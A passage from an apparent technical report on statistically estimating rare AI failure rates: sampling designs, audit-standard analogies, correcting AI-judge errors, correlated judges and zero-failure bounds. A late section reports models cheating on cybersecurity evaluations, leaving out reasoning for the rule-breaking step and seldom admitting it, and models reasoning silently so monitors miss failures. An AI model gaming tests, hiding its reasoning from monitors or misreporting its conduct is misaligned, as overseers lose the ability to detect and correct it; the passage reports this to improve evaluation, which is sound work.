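Exposure weighting ignores whatever the evaluator believes about failure rates. *Neyman allocation*, which goes back to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, uses those beliefs to make the estimate as precise as possible for a given number of reviews. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the rule as sampling each slice in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcomes within it. For total risk, where an outcome is either zero or the severity, that becomes

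$$n_i \propto N_i \, s_i \sqrt{p_i (1 - p_i)}$$

which is exposure weight multiplied by a term that grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate. A slice that almost never fails needs fewer reviews because its outcomes hardly vary.

The evaluator has to guess the rates $p_i$. With new invented guesses of 1% for general chat, 0.1% for health, 0.5% for coding agents and 0.1% for dangerous requests, Neyman allocation gives about 2,820, 1,790, 4,400 and 990 reviews respectively. The next table compares designs assuming these guesses are exactly right, which would make the true total risk 2.17 million units. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth if the evaluator draws interactions one by one rather than in clusters. The last column gives the chance that the sample includes at least one of that month's ten dangerous failures.

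| Design (invented example) | General chat | Health | Coding agents | Dangerous requests | Standard error | Chance of catching a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By volume | 9,000 | 900 | 99 | 1 | 3,460,000 | 0.1% |
| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 355,000 | 94% |
| By exposure | 1,584 | 3,169 | 3,486 | 1,761 | 348,000 | 86% |
| Neyman | 2,820 | 1,790 | 4,400 | 990 | 316,000 | 65% |
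| Half exposure, half Neyman | 2,200 | 2,480 | 3,940 | 1,380 | 324,000 | 77% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from no longer sampling in proportion to volume. Even with perfect guesses, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error by only about 9% compared with exposure weighting, and it makes the evaluator noticeably more likely to find no dangerous failures when some exist.

If the guessed failure rate for a dangerous slice is too low, the slice gets too few reviews. Dividing the reviews by forecast harm would cause the same problem, though the square root makes it less severe here. With a guess of one in a million for dangerous requests, the slice would get about 35 reviews, which would have only a 30% chance of including a failure if the true rate were 1%. A guess of zero would give it no reviews. Assigning half the reviews by exposure, as in the last row of the table, protects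 against a bad guess. It guarantees the dangerous slice about 880 reviews whatever the guess, and the standard error is less than 3% above the optimum.

#### Pilots

Calculating the allocation from a small pilot sample, instead of guessing, works badly when failures are rare. If a slice fails 0.1% of the time, 100 pilot reviews have about a 90% chance of containing no failure. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates no further reviews to the slice. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that use estimates from a sparse pilot without adjustment can do worse by more than a factor of ten.

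Their own method, TS-Neyman, allocates reviews one at a time. For every slice, it keeps a probability distribution over how variable the outcomes might be and draws one value at random from it. It then sends the next review to the slice where that review would reduce the variance most if the drawn values were true. A slice with few reviews has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes draws a high value for it and sends it another review. In a test on real online comments, the method's mean squared error was roughly 7–14% below that of equal allocation, a modest gain in line with the table above.

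Liu and colleagues avoid a pilot by running a smaller, cheaper model ten times on each question and using the variation in its answers to guess where the larger model's results will vary. They then add a constant of 0.75 to each slice's estimated standard deviation. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 0.5, the constant is always larger than the estimate it is added to, and no slice can be sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Their method still cut mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average. They tested it on benchmark questions with known answers, where errors are far more common than dangerous failures are in deployment. A large enough constant brings Neyman allocation close to exposure weighting. With a constant of 0.75 in the invented example, the dangerous slice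 would get about 1,710 reviews, and about 1,650 even if the evaluator guessed that it never failed.

Morikawa and colleagues note that when reviews differ in price, the optimal number of reviews in a slice is also inversely proportional to the square root of the price per review. If a biosecurity expert costs 100 times as much per review as an ordinary judge, the formula cuts the number of reviews in the expert's slice to a tenth, relative to the other slices. The evaluator may reasonably refuse to make this cut, for the same reason as before.

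### Exposure as book value

Financial auditors have the same difficulty, since a few large items often account for most of the money. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit sampling, gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. It describes value-weighted selection, in which the auditor samples individual euros rather than invoices and examines whichever invoice or balance contains them. A €10,000 balance is then a hundred times as likely to be examined as one of €100. The method is called *monetary unit sampling* when the auditor also sets the sample size and evaluates the results in monetary terms. The UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), describes value-weighted selection in the same words, and PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard for audits of US public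 companies, lists sampling with probability proportional to size among its random methods.

An exposure-weighted sample works the same way. The evaluator lays the system's 568 million units of exposure end to end, with each general-chat interaction occupying one unit and each dangerous request 10,000. The evaluator picks a random starting point within the first 56,800 units, then takes every 56,800th unit from there and reviews the interaction that contains it. A dangerous request has a 17.6% chance (10,000 / 56,800) of being selected.

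Exposure weight takes the place of book value because both are upper limits. A slice cannot do more harm than its exposure weight, just as a receivable recorded at €500 cannot be overstated by more than €500. Auditors also correct for selection as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does, by dividing the error they find in an item by the item's chance of being selected. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects $60,000 for the whole account.

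The comparison is weaker in two respects. Someone has to choose the severities, whereas book values are already in the ledger. Value-weighted sampling is also bad at finding items whose recorded value is too low, because they are unlikely to be selected. PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and suggests going to another source, such as shipping documents for sales that nobody recorded. An AI system has a similar problem when a dangerous request is misfiled as general chat, which lowers its chance of selection from 1 in 5.68 to 1 in 56,800. If the request were selected anyway, and the evaluator counted its failure at the true severity of 10,000, it would add 568 million units to the estimate, as much as the exposure of the entire system. User complaints or a separate search of the raw logs could serve as the other source.

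Both standards allow auditors to choose samples by judgement instead of chance. An auditor has other evidence to lean on, but a sample chosen by judgement has no known inclusion probabilities, so nothing in this arithmetic applies to it. Evaluators of AI systems would do better to borrow two of the auditors' stricter rules:

- Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item by any suitable means must treat it as misstated. PCAOB lets the auditor leave such items alone if counting them as misstated would not change the conclusion. In the invented example, 20 sampled transcripts that nobody could read would add up to 1.14 million units, more than half of the true total. Swapping them for readable ones assumes that the unreadable ones are just as safe.
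- IAASA's standard lets auditors leave an error out of the projection as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it is unrepresentative. Developers will often be tempted to describe an embarrassing failure as a freak, and this seems a fair standard to hold them to.

### When to stop

So far the number of reviews has been fixed in advance, but election auditors have thought harder about when to stop. Hall and colleagues list the audit laws of more than 20 US states, most of which told officials to hand-count a set share of ballots, such as those from 1% of precincts in California, and then stop. They argue that the size of the first sample matters less than having a sound rule for deciding whether to continue. Risk-limiting audits have such a rule, under which officials count a random sample, measure how strongly it supports the reported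 outcome, and keep enlarging it until the evidence is strong or they have counted every ballot. Some versions draw batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain, which plays the same role as book value.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable if the auditor stops sampling when the results look good enough. The interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when it is checked once, at a planned sample size, but checking it after every review gives it many more chances to miss. Shekhar and colleagues deal with this in financial audits by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can stop at any point, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid.

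The auditor uses imaginary bets to construct an interval for the misstated share of the money. For every possible value of that share, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the value before each draw. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning the stake into 20. The auditor therefore discards every value whose gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

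Shekhar and colleagues draw transactions one at a time, without replacement, and each remaining transaction's chance of being next is proportional to its reported value. In simulations, this reached the required precision with fewer reviews than uniform sampling, especially when a few transactions held most of the value. Sampling without replacement helps in their setting because an auditor working through a few hundred transactions soon accounts for much of the money. It would help much less here, because the 10,000 exposure-weighted reviews in the invented example cover only about 3% of the exposure.

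#### Help from an AI's predictions

Shekhar and colleagues also assume that the auditor has an AI system that predicts what fraction of each transaction's value is misstated. Ideally, the auditor would draw transactions in proportion to their value times the true misstated fraction, but the auditor does not know that fraction. If the AI's predictions are known to be accurate within, say, 10%, the auditor can use them instead. In simulations, this beat sampling by value alone.

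When the accuracy of the scores on new data is unknown, as it usually is, the method still draws the sample by value and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. If the reviewed transactions have higher scores than expected from the sampling odds, the estimate is probably too high, and the method lowers it. The size of the correction is estimated from earlier reviews, so it shrinks towards zero if the scores turn out to be unrelated to the truth. The method saved many reviews when the scores were closely related to the truth and few when they were not.

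Many developers have monitors that score interactions for signs of misbehaviour, so the same choice arises for AI systems. If they sample in proportion to a monitor's score, a failure that the monitor doesn't recognise will have a tiny chance of selection and, if selected, a very large weight. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem. On all four of their benchmarks, methods that set each question's chance of selection from a smaller model's uncertainty, then weighted the results by the inverse of that chance, did no better than uniform sampling. They attribute this to questions on which the small model was confident and the large one was not. Using the monitor to adjust the estimate instead, as Shekhar and colleagues do with uncertain scores, looks safer.

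### Taking only the riskiest cases

If the aim is to find failures, there is a simpler plan: rank every case by risk and review the top of the list. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tested this on pedestrian detection for self-driving cars. The protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, gives each slice of driving conditions a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{\text{severity}_i \times \text{exposure}_i \times \text{overreliance}_i}{\text{detectability}_i}$$

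Exposure in this formula means how plausible the condition is in the intended driving environment. Detectability is low for conditions the system is expected to find hard, and overreliance is the risk that good average performance leads people to trust the system too much. In the experiment, the weights ranged from 0.05 for motion blur to 0.23 for pedestrians near vehicles that might hide them. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to.

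Hüger scored 1,000 camera frames and took the 200 with the highest scores. A small off-the-shelf detector had a "critical failure" on 98.5% of them, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames and 35.0% of 200 frames chosen by a simple rule of thumb.

The jump is less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from skipping frames that could not count as critical failures. A critical failure is a frame that belongs to a risk slice and has at least one missed pedestrian. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 scored zero and so could not count, however many pedestrians the detector missed in them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 frames that could count, and Hüger's random sample had 68 critical failures, so the detector was probably failing in more than 90% of the eligible frames.

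Some of the skipped frames may be the worst ones. Three of the six slices (nearby vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, and crowds) depend on the detector spotting somebody. If it misses everyone in a frame, the frame scores zero unless it is also dark, blurred or full of glare. The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the supposedly harder ones. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's blind spots, and describes the results as measures of the audit's productivity, not as unbiased estimates of robustness.

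Nobody could calculate a failure rate for the whole set from the 98.5%, because 800 frames had no chance of selection. Those 800 included all three glare frames, even though glare was a listed hazard.

Hüger suggests adding random controls in future work, and PCAOB's auditing standards already describe a way to do this. Auditors examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept any sampling risk, sample the rest, project the sample's result to all the remaining items, and add this to the result from the items they examined in full. Applied to the driving data, the evaluator would keep the 200 riskiest frames, which contained 197 critical failures, and also review 100 random frames from the other 800, each representing eight frames. If 18 of the 100 were critical failures (an invented number), the estimate would be 197 + 18 × 8 = 341 in 1,000, or 34.1%. An AI developer could do the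 same by reviewing everything its monitors flagged and a random sample of the rest.

### Choosing the next case after seeing the last

In practice, testers who find something odd look for more of it, which can be compatible with estimating total risk. With the confidence sequence of Shekhar and colleagues, an auditor can change each item's odds of selection after every result, as long as they set the new odds before the next draw and give every remaining item that might be misstated some chance of selection. Testers following a hunch seldom set the odds in advance or give every such item a chance.

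Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what a tester can conclude without those conditions. They test whether a *failure mode* exists instead of estimating an average. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up more than some minimum share of all inputs and on which the system performs below a set threshold. At each step the auditor names a suspected failure mode, draws a random case from it and has that case judged.

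The audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means that the system is not robust. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will converge on failing subgroups within a budget of $m$ cases and keep sampling from them. Rejecting it means that the system has passed the audit.

For each hypothesis, the researchers keep a running score called an *e-process*, which is again the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when the audit stops, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Both limits hold however the auditor picks subgroups.

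In an invented example, the threshold is a failure rate of 1%, and the gambler bets that the rate in the suspected subgroup is 5%. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three failures in the first 47 cases would take the wealth past 20 and reject the null hypothesis for the model.

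Passing takes longer because the auditor might still find something until the budget runs out. The researchers prove that, before then, no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting the auditor's null. The second e-process therefore starts at case $m$. In the invented example, if its gambler bets on a failure rate of 0.1%, the system needs about 330 clean cases in a row after that point. Zhou and colleagues report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 cases, but they were looking for large and common problems. In their test on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, the threshold was 83% accuracy, and accuracy in the worst category was 58%. Testing for a limit of around one failure in 10,000 would take far more cases.

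The meaning of a pass depends on the auditor. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists, then, as the budget grows, a pass comes to mean that the system has none. With a weaker auditor, it means only that this particular search did not identify one. In simulations where the researchers had planted a failure mode in a science question-answering system, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed the system. The adaptive auditor, which retrained a model after each case to predict where the next failures would be, caught the failure mode far more often. A developer could presumably get a pass by choosing a weak auditor and setting a small budget.

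The minimum subgroup size, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% of inputs, is a further limit. A smaller slice can count only as part of a larger subgroup, which dilutes its failures. In the invented example, dangerous requests make up 0.01% of traffic. Even if the model failed on every one of them, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate of a subgroup of the minimum size. If the model almost never failed on anything else, it would have no failure mode at a 1% threshold. But the researchers' mathematics works for any probability distribution over inputs, so an evaluator could use one weighted by exposure. Dangerous requests would then count as 17.6% of the total, well above the minimum.

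## How do judging errors affect the result?

The calculations so far have treated every verdict as correct, but judges miss some failures and flag some interactions that were fine. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable interactions that it flags. (Many papers report *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.)

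In an invented example, a million interactions contain 100 failures, and an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads all of them. It flags 90 of the failures and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 interactions, so only about 8% of its flags are real failures. An evaluator who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%.

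This judge gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time, but acceptable interactions outnumber failures by about 10,000 to one, so most of its flags are wrong, as with the classifier that sorted requests into slices. If 10% of the interactions were failures, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

In the invented four-slice system, this judge would therefore distort the results for some slices much more than for others. The table uses the failure rates assumed earlier for Neyman allocation.

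| Slice (invented example) | True failure rate | True harm | Harm according to the judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1% | 900,000 | 899,000 | 1.0 |
| Health and emotional advice | 0.1% | 180,000 | 342,000 | 1.9 |
| Coding agents with tool access | 0.5% | 990,000 | 1,088,000 | 1.1 |
| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 0.1% | 100,000 | 190,000 | 1.9 |
| Total | | 2,170,000 | 2,519,000 | 1.2 |

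The estimate for general chat is right by luck, because the judge misses about as many failures there as it wrongly flags. The total is only 16% too high, but the estimate for dangerous requests is nearly double the true value.

### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the flags. If $p$ is the true failure rate, $q$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the judge flags a share $a = qp + f(1-p)$ of all interactions. Solving for $p$ gives

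$$p = \frac{a - f}{q - f}$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and adds confidence intervals. In the invented case, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%, which is the true rate.

The correction works here only because the evaluator knows the false-positive rate exactly. If the evaluator believes the rate is 0.1% but it is really 0.11%, the judge flags about 1,190 interactions and the formula gives 211 failures instead of 100. If the rate is really 0.09%, the judge flags about 990, which is fewer than the evaluator expects from false positives alone, so the formula gives a negative number. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the judge's sensitivity is really 80% rather than the assumed 90%, the estimate falls only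 from 100 to 89.

To measure this false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 acceptable interactions. Actual calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and measured its errors on 164 pairs. The false-positive rate of 3.2% came from three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. When the model flagged less than 3.2% of a set, the researchers put the corrected estimate at zero. This much uncertainty is tolerable when measuring something common, but it makes the estimate useless for a failure that happens once in 10,000 interactions.

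Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for uncertainty about the judge when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. The fewer human labels the evaluator has, the lower the flagged share must be for the system to pass. The paper also derives when adding a large set of AI verdicts makes the test more powerful than using the human labels alone. In the invented case, where the limit is 0.02%, the judge's false-positive rate would need to be below about 0.0045%, less than a twentieth of its current rate. Otherwise the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare.

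#### Error rates that don't carry over

Labels are expensive, but reusing a judge's error rates from one model to assess the next can reverse the comparison between them. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. A developer could make the same mistake about whether a new model is safer than the old one.

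Fiedler recommends reporting $q - f$, the denominator of the correction, for each model, and weakening the claim when this value is low or differs between models. This is sensible but not enough when failures are rare. The invented judge has a $q - f$ of 0.899, which looks excellent, but its corrected estimate still doubles if the false-positive rate is off by 0.01 percentage points.

The correction can't work if the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The AI judge did detect problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order-confirmation step, but its scoring form had only three headings (intent,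 brand voice and personalisation), so 113 of the notes went under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Testing the AI judge alone would have missed this failure, so an evaluator needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, up to the number that goes into the estimate.

### Two-stage review

*Two-stage review*, already suggested for developers' monitors, is the most direct way to deal with false positives. People check everything the AI judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Checking 1,090 flags would take a small team perhaps a week and leave 90 confirmed failures, so the false-positive rate is no longer needed.

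The misses are harder. The unflagged pile contains 998,910 interactions, ten of which are failures, or about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that misses are rarer than that, people would have to check $n$ unflagged interactions without finding a failure, where

$$(1 - 0.00001)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives $n$ of about 300,000. (For a pile of only a million, about 260,000 would do, because the sample uses up a good part of the pile.) At two minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years. And this judge would almost certainly fail the test, since a sample that large would include about three of its ten misses.

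The human checkers would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly called one acceptable interaction in 10,000 a failure, they would report about 30 false failures in 300,000 checks, and someone would have to review each one. If they recognised only 80% of real failures, finding none in 300,000 checks would show only that failures are rarer than one in 80,000.

Dividing the interactions into slices makes this more manageable. The dangerous slice of the invented system has only 10,000 interactions a month, so a developer with enough qualified experts could have them read every one. In general chat, where a single miss does little harm, a much looser bound is probably enough.

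### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the judge's error rates. An AI judge gives verdicts on everything, and people judge a small random sample. The evaluator takes the share that the AI flagged overall and subtracts the amount by which it overstated the failure rate in the human-checked sample. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$ for how far to rely on the AI:

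$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{rest}} - \bar a_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the human-checked sample that people call failures, and $\bar a_{\text{checked}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ are the shares that the AI flags in that sample and in everything else. The original method sets the weight $\lambda$ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average however bad the AI judge is, although a bad judge makes it less precise.

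This works well for common outcomes. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using human verdicts on a tenth of the comparisons. The tuned method gave 90% intervals about 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. For some judges, intervals from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true rate.

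The preference rates in that experiment were near 50%, and the accompanying simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, so neither tested rare failures. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the invented case, with 10,000 human checks, and adds two-stage review for comparison.

| Method (invented case, 100 true failures in a million) | Typical error, in failures |
|---|---|
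| Rogan–Gladen correction | 355 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 320 |
| Human checks of a random sample, no AI | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 96 |
| Two-stage review | 33 |

The original method is about three times less precise than ignoring the AI's verdicts. The human-checked sample contains about ten false positives, plus or minus three, and each represents 100 interactions in the full set, so chance variation alone shifts the estimate by about 300. Tuning avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.08, which almost entirely discards the AI's verdicts. With the same judge, tuned inference gives the precision of about 8% more human checks at a failure rate of 0.01%, compared with nearly eight times as many at 10%.

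Two-stage review does better because people check the flagged cases, which contain most of the failures. However, the figure of 33 makes it look slightly better than it is. After people check the 1,090 flagged cases, 8,910 checks remain for the unflagged ones, and there is about a 91% chance that these find no missed failures. In that case, the evaluator would estimate 90 failures, with an upper bound of about 430.

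More elaborate methods also use the AI's predictions to decide which cases people check. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on eight datasets. One dataset contained 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With human labels for 2.5% of the payments, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. The intervals from random sampling, and from prediction-powered inference with labels for randomly chosen payments, both contained it 92% of the time.

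The researchers suspect that the main causes were the rarity of fraud and the model's predictions. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so a human was unlikely to see them. A run that missed them produced an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow, with no sign of a problem. Coverage was close to 95% on the other seven datasets, where the outcome was more common, but simple random sampling was more efficient than the researchers' method on two of them.

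### Judges that miss the same things

A second AI judge might catch what the first one missed, if the two made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. (Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable.)

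A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine of them worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

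More accurate judges don't seem to make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from small open-weight models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. This correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard each item was for the small models, and they did not identify its cause.

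If missed failures were correlated that strongly, a second judge would help much less than an independent one. When two judges each miss 10% of failures, both would miss the same failure 1% of the time if they were independent, but about 6% of the time with a correlation of 0.56. In the invented case, the second judge would recover four of the ten missed failures instead of nine, and would add false positives of its own. Pairing unlike models might work better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the panel's effective size. However, the three frontier models from different companies were more accurate, getting 93.3% right by majority vote against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

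### Planting known failures

Random human checks measure sensitivity to rare failures poorly, because 10,000 of them would include about one failure on average. The evaluator can instead collect interactions that experts agree are failures, mix them unmarked into ordinary traffic, and count how many the pipeline flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 94%.

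OpenAI tested the AI judges that search ChatGPT's traffic in a similar way. Sheahan describes a test set made from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, in which problem cases are much more common than in actual use. A set like this can measure sensitivity, but it greatly overstates the share of flags that would be correct in actual use. If half the test cases were failures, 99.9% of the invented judge's flags would be correct, compared with 8% in its real traffic.

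Planted failures could also replace most of those 300,000 checks. Once people have confirmed 90 failures among the flagged interactions, the evaluator can divide by the measured sensitivity to estimate the total, 90 / 0.9 = 100. Given the uncertainty in the sensitivity, the total would be between about 96 and 106, whereas checking 8,910 unflagged interactions and finding no failures would rule out only totals above about 430.

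That precision depends on planted failures being as easy to spot as natural ones, which is doubtful. Someone had to recognise every planted failure first, so the collection probably leaves out subtle cases that both people and AI judges overlook. If the judge catches 90% of planted failures but only 60% of natural ones, the true total is 150. Random checks of unflagged interactions don't need this assumption, so it makes sense to use both methods and be suspicious if their results disagree. The planted set also has to stay separate from the examples used to write the judge's instructions. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluator who picks the judge that does best on a set of labels can't then use those labels, uncorrected, to certify a model.

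### When the evidence in the transcript gets thinner

Sensitivity also depends on what the judge can read. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge that reads a model's plan to fake a test result can easily catch it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier model to monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning text.

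This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are declining, some faster than the institute had expected. Models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes.

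Missing reasoning was already a problem in the institute's cybersecurity tests that summer, in which all five models cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute relied on an AI monitor and manual review.

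A judge's sensitivity can therefore fall when a new model arrives, even if the judge hasn't changed. Planted failures need to come from the model under review, or at least from one that writes out as little of its reasoning. If they come from an older model whose written reasoning revealed the failures, the evaluator will overestimate how many of the new model's failures the judge can catch.

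## What does a sample without failures show?

Even with a perfect judge, a model that fails on average once in 10,000 interactions has about a 37% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 10,000. But a sample without failures does make high failure rates implausible, and the evaluator can calculate how high a rate is still plausible.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is $p$ and the reviews are independent, the chance that $n$ reviews are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

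$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean reviews, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate how many clean reviews a claim requires.

| Claim: failures are rarer than | Clean reviews required | Working time at two minutes a review |
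|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 50,000 years |

Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra tests, since going from 95% to 99% only replaces the 3 with 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example that 4,602 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The paper adds that this assumes a perfect judge and tests that represent real use.

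A model has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. Suppose an evaluator plans 30,000 reviews to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 20,000 interactions has half the permitted failure rate, but it would complete all 30,000 reviews without a failure only 22% of the time. For a model that fails once in 100,000, the figure is 74%. The evaluator could plan to tolerate one failure, but would then need about 47,000 reviews.

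### Exact bounds and the normal approximation

The rule of three is a special case of the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934. If the sample contains $k$ failures, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. When $k$ is zero, it reduces to $(1-p)^n$. For large samples, the bound is close to $3.00/n$ for no failures, $4.74/n$ for one, $6.30/n$ for two and $7.75/n$ for three.

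Many evaluations of AI models use a normal approximation instead, which takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}}$$

If the sample contains no failures, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. Taken literally, the formula implies that three clean reviews prove a model can never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports this problem on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some models' intervals shrank to a single point and others extended beyond the range from 0 to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

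That shortfall is far worse for rare failures. It looks mild because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end. With 10,000 reviews of a model that fails once in 10,000 interactions, 37% of samples contain no failures, and each of these gives an interval from zero to zero, which misses the true rate.

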